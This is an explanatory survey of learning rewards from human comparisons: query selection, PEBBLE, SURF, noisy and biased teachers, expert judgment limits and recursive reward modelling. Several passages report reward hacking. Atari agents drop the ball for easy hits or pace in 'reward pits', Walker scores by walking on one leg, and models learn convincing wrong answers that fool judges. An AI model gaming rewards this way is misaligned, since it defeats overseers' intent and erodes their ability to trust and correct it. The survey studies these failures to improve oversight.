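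Their program then revises its starting belief. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the well-taught features, erases what it inferred about the neglected ones, and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. It still chooses questions by information gain, and since the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, it picks pairs of movements that differ in those.

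The researchers tested this on two simulated kitchen and desk scenes with a robot arm, in which the demonstrations neglected one or two of the four relevant features. They evaluated the learned reward by how well the movements it ranked highest scored under the true reward. Compared with standard active learning, which starts from the uncorrected demonstrations, the new method scored 13.0 percent higher on average after 5 questions and 11.3 percent higher after 10. The largest gap was 30.8 percent, after 4 questions, in a scene where the demonstrations neglected both the distance between a utensil and a person and whether the utensil pointed at the person.

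The program can also explain a question with a message that names the feature it is unsure of and asks the person to focus on it. In a study with 12 people, corrected starting beliefs and explanations each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers told the participants what the robot should care about. They also gave the program the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test whether the program can identify them itself.

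With explanations, when only one feature had been neglected in the simulations, the learned reward improved quickly, then got worse as the program asked more questions. Someone who looks only at the distance from a person's head gives no information about how to weigh it against keeping the cup upright. As the program became more certain about the neglected feature, it gave that feature more weight at the expense of the others. One participant in the study likewise wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature over everything else. The researchers suggest widening the person's attention as the answers accumulate, but they have not tested this.

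Participants watched the movements in a simulator because arbitrary movements would be unsafe on a real arm. Merker and colleagues considered filtering out dangerous movements, but people would then see only acceptable behaviour, and a reward model trained only on such behaviour tends to score bad behaviour too highly.

### Asking about behaviour that never happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method for asking people about behaviour that no agent has carried out. The program first trains a model of how the environment responds to actions, using recordings made without human feedback. It then uses this model to compose a trajectory, shows it to a person and learns from the answer.

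They illustrate the advantage with the trolley problem, in which a train is heading for people on the track and the driver can divert it. One possible reward function puts saving the most lives first, and another forbids diverting the train towards anyone. Both favour diverting if the other track is empty and staying if it has more people on it, so a person could judge thousands of such scenes without revealing which rule they hold. The rules disagree when there are more people ahead and at least one on the other track. A program that only records what usually happens may never come across that informative scene.

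To compose a trajectory τ, the program maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J is a measure of how useful the question would be, and p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the model of the environment. The number λ sets how realistic the result has to be. If λ is zero, the trajectory may be incomprehensible to the person. If it is too large, the program can't move far from ordinary behaviour.

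Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J in turn. The first selects behaviour on which several reward networks disagree, and the second selects behaviour unlike anything the person has judged. The third selects behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which can expose errors that all the networks share, such as a high score for holding the feeding robot's spoon behind the person's head. Searching for disagreement gives no reason to ask about such behaviour, but searching for high predicted reward can find it, so the person can correct the mistake before any policy learns to exploit it. The fourth selects behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger that a well-behaved agent would seldom produce.

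The person labels each step of these trajectories good, neutral or unsafe instead of comparing the trajectories. In a simple navigation task, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent trained on it never entered one. The baseline methods didn't learn about any of the unsafe states, and their agents failed in 75 percent of attempts. The learned rewards still worked when agents started from positions unlike those in training, both in the navigation task and in a car-racing game.

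The experiments used simulated users, so they don't show how well people judge invented scenes. The method also depends on its model of the environment, which was trained in the experiments on recordings of random policies that visited a wide variety of states. A model trained without examples of anything like a crash may not be able to depict one.

With ReQueST, the teacher can answer every query before the agent starts to act on the learned reward. The teacher must still answer in several rounds, because the program generates new trajectories after each update of the reward model. These trajectories can include behaviour that only a reward-hacking policy would otherwise have reached.

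### Whether to ask at all

Every rule so far ranks questions against each other and assumes the program will ask the best one. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) adds the option of not asking. Its agent collects reward at every step but sees how much it got only if it accepts a penalty c. It tries to maximise the total reward minus the total penalties.

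An agent plays a row of slot machines whose average payouts it doesn't know, and in each round it can pay to see the payout. The best strategy is to pay for some number of rounds and then never pay again. If the agent doesn't look in one round, it knows just as much in the next but has fewer rounds left to use what it would learn, so looking can only have become less worthwhile.

The difficulty is deciding when to stop. One more look seldom changes which machine seems best, so a rule that values each look separately puts its value near zero and stops too soon. Krueger and colleagues' rule instead estimates m, the number of looks in a row that it would take to change the agent's mind. The agent pays only if

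c × m < α × (expected loss from settling on the current favourite now)

where α is a weight that the designer sets. Suppose a change of mind would take ten looks at a price of 2 each, α is 1, and settling now would lose an expected 0.01 per round. With 10,000 rounds left, the expected loss is 100, so paying 20 makes sense. With 1,000 rounds left it is 10, and the agent should stop. In tests the rule never quite beat the best alternative for a given price, but it coped better when the price changed.

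When actions lead from one situation to another, some questions are useless because their answers can't affect which action is best. Every chess game starts from the same position, so knowing its reward can't help a player choose between moves. In a test environment with a long corridor that forks at the end, the agent should ask only about the two end points. Rules that estimated the value of each answer did better there because they didn't lead the agent to ask about the corridor. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a path that forks early, where the agent should ask about every reward after the fork because each one affects which branch is better.

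Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty for each question, such as the time it takes to answer, from its expected information gain. Their program stops asking when the result is negative for every question. The designer therefore has to express a person's time in bits, rather than in units of the task's reward as in Krueger and colleagues' method.

A price per answer doesn't cover the full cost of a teacher. Krueger and colleagues point out that keeping a person "on-call", ready to respond without delay, is costly even when the agent rarely asks. Their agent needs such a person because it can ask only about the action it is taking now. If it could also ask about past or imagined actions, which they leave to future work, it could save its questions until the person had time.

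## Getting more out of each answer

When the reward model is a neural network, choosing questions well has often only slightly reduced the number of answers needed. Researchers have reduced it far more by changing other parts of training, so that the first clips are worth comparing and each answer affects more of what the policy learns.

### Exploring before the first question

An untrained policy twitches at random, and two clips of random twitching give a teacher little to choose between. Christiano and colleagues spent a quarter of their robot comparisons on such clips. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, let the agent explore for 10,000 steps before anyone answers a question. In this phase the agent earns an *intrinsic reward*, which the program computes from the agent's own experience without a teacher:

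intrinsic reward = log(distance to the k-th nearest situation seen so far)

A situation is a list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, so the program can measure the distance between any two situations. If the robot is lying in a posture it has often been in, many stored situations are close by and the reward is low. If it has just stood up for the first time, even the nearest ones are far away and the reward is high. An agent that maximizes this reward gathers a wide range of experience. The first question put to the teacher might then be about a robot that rolls and a robot that crawls.

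How much the exploration phase helps depends on the task. When Lee and colleagues added it to their own version of the 2017 method, performance improved on two of three walking and running tasks. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, found little benefit for simulated robot arms. They suggest that a running robot can quickly pass through a good share of its possible postures, whereas an arm has to reach and manipulate a particular object, which an agent looking for novelty may never do.

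### Relabelling old experience

PEBBLE also changes the reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy-gradient methods used in 2017 learn from the policy's latest trajectories and then discard them. PEBBLE uses Soft Actor-Critic, an *off-policy* algorithm that stores every step and trains on the stored steps repeatedly, so it needs much less new experience. But each stored step includes the reward the agent received at the time. When new answers change the reward model, those rewards become out of date, and training on them can be unstable.

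PEBBLE therefore recomputes them, in a loop:

1. At fixed intervals, the program picks pairs of clips and the teacher compares them.
2. The program fits the reward model to all the answers so far.
3. It runs the new reward model over every stored step and overwrites the old reward.
4. The policy trains on the stored steps, and adds new ones, until the next session of questions.

Suppose an early reward model gives Hopper 0.6 for leaning backwards, because the early clips that came closest to a flip began that way. After a few more sessions, it gives −0.2. The third step lets the latest answers change what the policy learns from all of the agent's past experience. Without it, thousands of stored timesteps would still reward leaning back.

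Lee and colleagues tested the two changes separately on Quadruped, a four-legged robot, with 1,400 answers from a synthetic teacher. Relabelling improved the result a great deal, and exploration improved it further. With the same number of answers, PEBBLE matched Soft Actor-Critic trained on the true reward on all three walking and running tasks. The 2017 method, rebuilt with a newer policy-gradient algorithm, received up to 2,100 answers and still fell short of that algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward on six tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm performs tasks such as opening a window. It was given many more answers for these, between 2,500 and 50,000.

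The researchers also taught some behaviours themselves, in at most an hour each. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 answers, compared with about 900 in 2017. Both figures come from people who knew the algorithm and judged success by eye, so they are only roughly comparable. Quadruped learned to wave a front leg from 200 answers. Walker, a two-legged robot, had earned the top score on its standard hand-written reward by walking on one leg. It learned to use both legs from 200 answers.

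### Pseudo-labels and cropped clips

A PEBBLE run stores far more pairs of clips than a teacher compares. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses the reward model to label some of the rest. If the model predicts with a probability above 0.99 (0.999 for some tasks) that a teacher would prefer one clip, the program records that preference as a *pseudo-label* and trains the model on it as though a teacher had given it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the clips' total scores must differ by at least 4.6 points for the first threshold and 6.9 for the second.

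Each pseudo-label changes the reward model only slightly, because the size of a correction depends on how unexpected the answer is. But pseudo-labels require no extra work from the teacher, and each training batch can include up to four of them for every judged pair, depending on how many pass the threshold. A lower threshold of 0.95 let in too many mistakes and gave worse results. No threshold protects against a mistake the reward model is sure of. If it confidently rates a spoon behind a person's head above one at the mouth, pseudo-labels will reinforce that error.

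SURF also gets more training data from each answer. Someone who prefers one clip to another would probably still prefer it if both were a little shorter. SURF shows the teacher 60-step clips, then cuts both to the same random length between 45 and 55 steps, starting each at a random point. One answer gives 1,441 possible variants, though they overlap heavily. The assumption fails when the cut removes the moment that decided the teacher's preference.

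On the Meta-World task of opening a window, SURF needed 400 answers to match the performance of training on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. On Walker, SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was largest with the fewest answers, 50 or 100. Pseudo-labels and cropping each helped on their own, and using both worked best.

Ibarz and colleagues tried a similar idea on Atari in 2018, training the reward model on screens that no one had judged as well as those someone had. This only slightly reduced the number of answers needed, and it made training less stable. They wondered whether the technique suits game rewards, which can change abruptly between screens that look alike. SURF did work from images, matching the true reward on Walker with 200 answers, but a walking robot's reward changes more smoothly than a game's score.

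### Starting from related tasks

A reward model usually begins with random weights, so the teacher's first answers have to teach it that touching the window matters at all. Hejna and Sadigh give it a head start from other tasks. Fitting one reward model to all the earlier tasks together would not work well, because some want opposite things, such as an open door and a closed one. They use *meta-learning*, which looks for starting weights that a few corrections can adapt to any of the tasks. If w stands for the weights and α for the size of a correction, one correction for task i is

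wᵢ′ = w − α × (gradient of the loss on task i's comparisons)

The pretraining chooses w so that the loss *after* this correction, added up over the earlier tasks, is as small as possible.

On a new task, the program queries the teacher in short sessions. After each session, it resets the reward model to its starting weights and adapts it again to all the answers collected so far for that task. A version that instead kept adapting the model from its current weights did worse.

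On six Meta-World tasks not used in pretraining, this method needed 200 to 2,500 answers, a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budgets, and succeeded almost every time on nearly all of them. PEBBLE could not learn a useful policy from so few answers. The simulated robot Half-Cheetah had to run at exactly 1.5 metres per second. After pretraining on ten other speeds, the method learned this task from about 100 answers, while PEBBLE did not come close with 1,000.

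The pretraining used far more comparisons than it saved. Hejna and Sadigh took ten earlier tasks in 25 variations each and generated 6,000 comparisons for every variation, or 1.5 million in all. A program produced them from existing reward functions, so they required no human time. When no such reward functions exist, Hejna and Sadigh suggest generating comparisons by preferring the behaviour of a policy trained for a task to that of policies trained for other tasks.

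Pretraining the reward model on earlier tasks can also hinder learning. When a person taught the arm to close a door, PEBBLE made some progress by slamming the arm into the door, which is a valid way to close it, but the pretrained reward model favoured grasping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh expect that starting from random weights would work better if a new task is very different from the earlier ones.

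They also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real Franka Panda arm. When the task was to move its hand to a point, the arm missed by about 6 centimetres on average, compared with 10 to 13 for PEBBLE. The researchers had defined success as a miss of 2.5 centimetres or less.

*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses answers from earlier tasks to train a program to recognise which of two known preferences a movement follows. The program then labels demonstrations of new tasks itself, correctly in 96.4 percent of cases. The preferences must come from a fixed list, so the program can't learn one that nobody expressed in the earlier tasks.

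### Adding demonstrations

If a person can perform a task, an hour of demonstrating it may teach an agent more than an hour of comparing clips. Ibarz and colleagues gave their Atari agents recordings of three to nine games by an expert tester, or 12 to 84 minutes of play. The agent first learns to copy the recordings, so the first 500 questions are about play that already looks something like the expert's. The program can then add 1,000 comparisons without asking anyone, by pairing clips of the agent's early play with random clips of the expert's and recording the expert's as better.

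The recordings typically halved the human time an agent needed to reach a given level of performance. In Qbert, an agent with the recordings and about 1,100 answers did better than one with 6,800 answers and no recordings. At 750 answers an hour, the first agent needed about an hour and a half of judging plus 84 minutes of play, while the second needed nine hours of judging. Often a single recorded game gave much of the benefit.

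Comparisons alone had produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Agents with the recordings and the automatic comparisons scored about 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, where the expert averaged 33,000, and about 52,000 in Private Eye, where the expert averaged 72,000.

Recordings of weak play can hurt agents' performance. In Enduro, the expert averaged 641 points, which agents without recordings easily beat, and the recordings held back the agents that used them. In Breakout, the expert never used the best trick, which is to send the ball through a gap so that it bounces behind the wall, and the automatic comparisons lowered the agents' scores.

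The demonstrator can record the games before training and then leave, and the teacher who compares clips later can be someone else.

With a real robot, one person can demonstrate and judge at the same time. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a supervisor takes over whenever the robot goes wrong, and the program treats the supervisor's action as preferred to one that the policy would have taken. Over five tasks, this raised the average success rate by 24.5 percent and made training converge 1.3 times faster. *OHP-RL* (2026) also treats takeovers as preferences, on three tasks with a Franka arm. As in HG-DAgger, the supervisor has to keep watching the robot.

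### Planning where to explore

PEBBLE's agent looks for novelty only before the first question, and the other methods for saving questions depend on related tasks or an expert. The agent in *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses no pretraining, related tasks or expert, and it chooses what to explore while the teacher is answering.

To do this, it learns to predict how its actions change the situation, as well as what the teacher wants. It also learns a value function, an estimate of the reward that will follow once a plan ends. The program trains several copies of each of these models and uses their disagreement as its measure of uncertainty. At every step it imagines 512 short sequences of actions, keeps the best 64, and draws new ones similar to them, six times over. Each sequence of H actions gets the score

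score = Σ γᵗ (r + λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂) + γᴴ (v + λ₃u₃)

Here r is the predicted reward at step t, v is the value at the end, and γ is the discount factor. The terms u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the uncertainties about the reward, the environment and the value, and the program adjusts their weights λ as it runs. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again.

A sequence can therefore score high because its predicted reward is high or because its outcome is uncertain. This can lead the agent to behaviour that the reward model overrates, but the teacher can still correct the scores. When the feedback budget runs out, the program drops the bonuses and uses an ordinary learned policy.

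Nabail and colleagues tested this on ten Meta-World tasks with budgets of 500 to 10,000 answers. They compared it with RUNE, which gives a bonus only for uncertainty about the reward, and with Meta-Reward-Net, which adjusts the reward model according to how well the value function performs. The third baseline was their own method without its bonuses or its way of choosing questions. They averaged the success rate over a whole run of a million steps, so success early in the run counts as much as success at the end.

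UBP2 averaged 76.1 percent, compared with 62.6 for the stripped-down version, 61.6 for Meta-Reward-Net and 60.8 for RUNE. The largest gain was in opening a drawer, where UBP2 scored 77.7 percent and the best baseline scored 43.7. RUNE was better at pressing the button on a coffee machine, and using a hammer remained difficult, at 29.9 percent even with 10,000 answers. In a test with camera images in place of sensor readings, a method that doesn't plan did better than UBP2 at making Half-Cheetah run.

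Removing the bonus for uncertainty about the reward lowered the average only slightly, to 75.5, while removing the one for uncertainty about the environment lowered it to 69.8. On these tasks, the agent gained more from exploring to learn the physics than from exploring to learn what the teacher wanted. Nabail and colleagues also prove that the agent's total shortfall from the best policy grows more slowly than the number of attempts. The proof assumes models with reliable error estimates, which neural networks don't guarantee, and they don't work out how many comparisons the reward model needs.

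### How often the teacher still has to be there

These methods greatly reduce the time a person would spend answering. Contractors in 2017 took three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, 50,000 answers would take 42 to 69 hours, and 2,500 would take 2 to 3.5 hours. But all of these methods still need answers in batches while the policy trains.

| Method and task | Teacher | Answers | Answers per session | Steps between sessions | Sessions |
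|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, Walker | program | 1,400 | 140 | 20,000 | 10 |
| PEBBLE, sweeping an object into a hole | program | 50,000 | 128 | 4,800 | about 390 |
| SURF, opening a window | program | 400 | 10 | 5,000 | 40 |
| Hejna and Sadigh, sweeping | program | 2,500 | 20 | 5,000 | 125 |
| Hejna and Sadigh, closing a door | person | 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 10 |
| UBP2, closing a door | program | 500 | 12 | 2,500 | 42 |
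| UBP2, sweeping | program | 5,000 | 25 | 2,500 | 200 |

The person who taught the arm to close a door trained four policies at once and so gave 400 answers in total. At the 2017 pace, that many answers would take 20 to 33 minutes, but the job took about an hour because the policies had to train between sessions. On a real robot, which can't run faster than real time, the gaps between sessions would be longer.

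A smaller question budget can let the teacher leave sooner. In the UBP2 experiments, the questions ran out between a tenth and just over halfway through the million steps, and the policy trained on a frozen reward model for the rest of the run.

Nearly all these counts come from synthetic teachers, the only kind SURF and UBP2 used. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) reports that most research on learning from preferences in robotics replaces people with a known reward function because of the cost. A program can be consulted 390 times in a run without inconvenience, and it can correctly rank two clips that no person could tell apart. Hejna and Sadigh ran into this problem when they replaced the program with a person. Often, the questions on which their reward networks disagreed most showed two movements that looked identical. To make such questions rarer, they chose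 half of the robot-arm questions at random. They also let the person skip them, but each skipped question still used up part of the budget.

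## What real people's answers are like

Most of these answer counts come from synthetic teachers, which never misread a clip, lose patience or change their minds. A person can be available throughout training and answer every query within seconds, yet still often pick the worse clip. The reward model fits whatever answers it receives, so the result of training depends on how often people make mistakes and which kinds they make.

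### A program that makes human mistakes

Measuring the damage with real people is slow, and nobody can look up the reward function in a person's head to see which answers were wrong. For B-Pref, Lee and colleagues therefore wrote a synthetic teacher that departs from the true reward in ways a person might. Given two clips, it adds up the true reward of each and follows these steps:

1. If neither total reaches a *skip threshold*, it declines to answer, as a person might when both clips show nothing worth having.
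2. If the totals differ by less than a *tie threshold*, it calls the clips equally good.
3. Otherwise it picks a clip at random, with probabilities that depend on a *rationality constant* β and a discount factor γ.
4. With probability ε, the *error rate*, it then gives the opposite answer.

In the third step, the probability of picking the first clip is

P = e^(βG₁) / (e^(βG₁) + e^(βG₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with two additions. One is the constant β, which sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. If G₁ is 2 and G₂ is 1, the teacher picks the first clip half the time when β is 0, 73 percent of the time when β is 1, and 99 percent of the time when β is 5.

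The discount factor γ models short-sightedness, because someone who has just watched a clip may remember the end best. G is the sum of the clip's rewards, with each step's reward multiplied by γ once for every step that follows it. With γ at 0.9, the reward ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one, and the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about two thirds of the total weight.

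A teacher with a low β errs mostly on pairs with similar rewards, while a teacher with a high ε errs on easy and hard pairs alike. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that errors from a high ε produce answers that no reward function can explain.

Lee and colleagues tested a perfect teacher and five imperfect ones, changing one setting at a time. PEBBLE and the rebuilt 2017 method both did fairly well when the answers were correct. Teachers who skipped pairs or declared ties produced better agents on Quadruped than the perfect teacher, who names a winner however small the difference. But both methods often did poorly when the teacher reversed 10 percent of its answers or when β was 1.

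Wrong answers reduce the information a learner gets from each query. If a teacher reverses one choice in ten, each answer contains at most 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits, where h is the binary entropy function, so the learner needs about twice as many answers as it would from a teacher who makes no mistakes. Wrong answers also tend to be unexpected, and unexpected answers change the reward model most. Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing, a standard remedy that trains a network towards slightly less certain answers, but it did not help.

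Real error rates are about this high. Ibarz and colleagues found that their contractors mislabelled 5 to 10 percent of pairs. When they gave a synthetic teacher similar error rates, scores fell little in most Atari games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. They had designed their reward model to allow for 10 percent of answers being random, which may be why errors hurt their method less than the methods in B-Pref.

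### Errors that follow a pattern

People's mistakes are probably not scattered at random. If they were, a program could look for answers that conflict with the rest and drop them. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) gives the example of a video in which a ball is barely visible. A teacher who keeps overlooking the ball gives answers that agree with one another and fit a reward function in which the ball doesn't matter.

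Li and colleagues simulated several patterns of teacher error on walking and running tasks, with 10 to 40 percent of the answers wrong. In one, the teacher was more likely to err when the two clips were similar. In another, the chance of an error depended on how much force the robot's joints used, because big swings in force can make a movement look unstable. They also reversed the answers about pairs that were hardest for the reward model to separate.

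They then trained agents with RIME, a leading method for filtering out wrong answers. Some of the error patterns made its agents much worse, and in most settings methods without a filter did better. But on Walker, RIME handled the errors that depended on force better than random ones, and its advantage there grew with the error rate.

### People compared with programs

On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that 700 answers from a person were as useful as 350 to 700 from the synthetic teacher. The exception was Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, which learned significantly better from people. The instructions told the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this helped. The official reward function contained a similar bonus, but it helped less.

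On the Atari games, agents trained on people's answers often did about as well as agents trained on 40 percent fewer answers from the program. The researchers suggest that people's answers were less useful because people make mistakes, different contractors may judge the same run by different standards, and contractors work at an uneven pace. If a contractor judges several hundred pairs in one evening and none the next day, most of the answers are about whatever the policy was doing that evening. Progress on Hopper was irregular because one contractor didn't follow the planned schedule.

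More recent comparisons, on agents trained from recorded behaviour, give similar results. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score across seven datasets of 75.5 with people's answers and 78.6 with a program's. For the four robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door, the answers came from four people with no background in robotics, and the scores hardly changed. The largest drop was on a walking-robot dataset, from 108.1 with the program's answers to 90.8 with people's.

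People did far worse on recordings of a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that their answers contradicted the true reward in 60 percent of cases on one dataset and 55 percent on another. Guessing would contradict it about half the time. Either the viewers couldn't tell which clip was better, which is much harder than seeing whether an arm has opened a door, or they judged by something other than the true reward.

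### Steering instead of judging

Ibarz and colleagues told their contractors, who had no experience with reinforcement learning, to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. But the contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, apparently to encourage it to go further.

Preferences meant as encouragement backfired by creating what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. A reward model cannot distinguish encouragement from other preferences. If a contractor favours clips in which the character walks towards a key, the model learns to reward walking in that direction, and an agent may then get more reward by walking back and forth than by picking up the key.

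In Pong and Breakout, the contractors gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised dying, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In these three games, people's answers led to clearly worse scores than the synthetic teacher's. People did better only in BeamRider, probably because their hints happened to suit the game.

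Results in these experiments are measured by the game's score, so an annotator who wants something else counts as wrong. Someone who penalises dying may really prefer a cautious player. But nobody wanted an agent that drops the ball to get an easy restart, so at least some of the loss came from annotators trying to steer the agent, not from a difference in taste.

The upright Ant shows that hints can work. The researchers gave the instruction, all the contractors followed it, and the robot has to stay upright to walk.

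### Several teachers, one reward model

Large projects divide the queries among many people. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) simulated this with 100 synthetic teachers, each with its own randomly chosen settings for rationality, short-sightedness, ties and errors. Error rates ranged from 0 to 20 percent, and each query was equally likely to go to any teacher.

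Their method makes the reward model less sensitive to contradictory answers. The network turns an observation and an action into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, then computes the reward from a random draw from it. During training, a penalty keeps this distribution close to a fixed standard one, so the rewards for different behaviours stay within a narrow range. The penalty worked well only when it was large, although designers usually keep such penalties small.

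The method also combines several reward models and gives more weight to the confident ones. A network that has learned nothing about a situation tends to output the standard distribution, so the method measures confidence by how far the output is from that distribution. When added to PEBBLE, the method restored much of the performance lost to the unreliable teachers on both walking and robot-arm tasks.

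If a program knows how reliable each teacher is, it can also choose whom to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found that the most reliable teacher isn't always the best choice. Suppose restaurant A is better than restaurant B. A perfect teacher picks A every time, whatever the size of the gap. A teacher with β = 1 picks A about 52 percent of the time if the gap is 0.1 and 88 percent of the time if it is 2, so you can estimate the gap from how often this teacher picks B. Ibarz and colleagues had run into the same problem with their program, which gave the same answer when comparing rewards of 10 and 11 as when comparing 10 and 100.

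In a simulation with 21 teachers and three restaurant features, choosing the teacher for each question worked better than always asking the most reliable one. The program asked reliable teachers at first, to learn which restaurants were better, and less reliable ones later, to learn by how much. The method requires knowing each teacher's reliability, β, in advance, and a real project would have to estimate it.

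In both studies, the teachers all have the same reward function and differ only in how well they express it, but real people also want different things. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers assessed 900 replies from AI assistants, with about five assessments per reply. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the average worker's agreement with the others' mean score was 0.32. Some of the disagreement comes from haste or lack of knowledge and some may be difference of opinion, but the figure doesn't separate them.

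Fitting a single reward model to many people's answers treats all their disagreement as error. Suppose 60 of a taxi's 100 passengers like a fast ride best, a moderate one next and a slow one least, and the other 40 have the opposite order. Whichever two rides they compare, 60 percent choose the faster one. The fitted model is the same as it would be for one passenger who mildly prefers speed and often answers by mistake. Reinforcement learning then maximizes the predicted reward, however small the margin, so the taxi always drives fast. Forty people get the ride they like least, although nobody ranked the moderate ride last.

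The answers also leave out how much each person cares. They would be the same even if the 60 hardly noticed the speed and the 40 felt sick.

Pooled answers can be inconsistent even when each person's answers are consistent. If a third of people rank three rides A, B, C from best to worst, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three rides the same score.

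Alternatively, a system can learn different rewards for different groups of people. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) sorts users into groups by their feedback and learns representative rewards, using simulated users to test how well the sorting works when each user gives little feedback. Grouping suits a household robot that can treat each owner differently, but passengers who share a taxi still need a way to reconcile their preferences. Leike and colleagues deliberately leave open whose preferences an agent should follow and how to trade them off.

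### When looking isn't enough

All these experiments assume that a careful person could give the right answer by watching. The official rewards for Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks deduct points when the joints push too hard. The researchers removed this penalty because nobody can see the force in a video clip, but an engineer who worries about worn-out motors couldn't remove it.

Many outcomes take effort and expertise to judge even when the judge can see everything. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected realistic tasks from 44 occupations, which take a professional seven hours on average. People from the same occupation then compared finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour, whereas comparing a pair of Atari clips takes a few seconds. At an hour each, the 5,500 answers for one Atari game would take nearly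 three years of full-time work.

The experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and experts erred independently, each would be right about 82 percent of the time, and an hour of expert work would yield about a third of a bit of information.

The evaluation group METR found similar uncertainty among programmers. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed proposed code changes without knowing whether a human or an AI model had written them. The changes included 47 human-written ones that the same projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. They lacked their usual automatic checks, which may explain some of the refusals, and on average they rated the 47 changes as 90 percent of the way to acceptable.

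In the same study, the maintainers would have refused about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, even after an adjustment for the maintainers' own inconsistency. Some of the refused changes broke other code, some did not solve the problem, and others were badly written. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, so the study doesn't show what current models could achieve. But a reward based on the tests alone would have reinforced work that experts reject, so the maintainers' judgments add information that the tests lack.

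Agreement also depends on the question. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of papers in Nature-family journals. Two scientists assessing the same criticism agreed 86 percent of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60 percent of the time on which of three levels of significance it had. The 86 percent figure is hard to interpret, because two statistics that allow for chance agreement put it at 0.28 and 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

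Experts can agree and still miss the same thing. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which researchers planted errors in manuscripts and sent them out for peer review. The reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors, and training the reviewers helped little.

A judge who expects the work to be good may be even easier to fool. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people to assess answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and told them that the model was usually but not always right. In one study, 192 people faced questions that were hard for non-specialists, and some first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading them improved accuracy where the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In the other, people checked long answers by searching online and became more confident in the model's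 answers, even the wrong ones.

Consistent errors of judgment would do more harm during training than accidental wrong choices. If people tend to believe convincing wrong answers, the reward model learns to score those answers highly, and the policy learns to produce more of them. More feedback from the same people would reinforce the problem.

### Agents that help the judge

One response is to ask experts for partial answers. Even the best experts know only a narrow field, so a heart specialist may not know which of four diagnoses is right but may be sure that one of them is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to use such answers to estimate an AI system's accuracy and to improve the system. More of these answers are needed, because ruling out one of four equally likely options gives 0.42 bits of information, while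 naming the right one gives 2.

In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed a more ambitious scheme called *recursive reward modelling*. A person first trains an agent on a task they can judge unaided. That agent then helps the person judge a second agent's work on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. An agent could help by writing summaries, providing background information or answering smaller questions the person gives it.

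One example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel for every comparison would take too long. Helper agents could summarise the plot, check the grammar, follow how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and a person can judge the results, so the helpers can also learn from human feedback.

Leike and colleagues use an analogy from logic to explain the possible gain from giving a person helpers. Without help, a person can train an agent to find an x that makes a statement φ(x) true, as long as they can check φ(x). With one helper, the statement can have the form "there is an x such that, for every y, φ(x, y)". The agent proposes a piece of work x, the helper looks for the most damaging objection y, and the person only has to decide whether the objection succeeds. Each further helper adds another such layer, and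 a few layers are enough to express nearly any statement that mathematicians care about.

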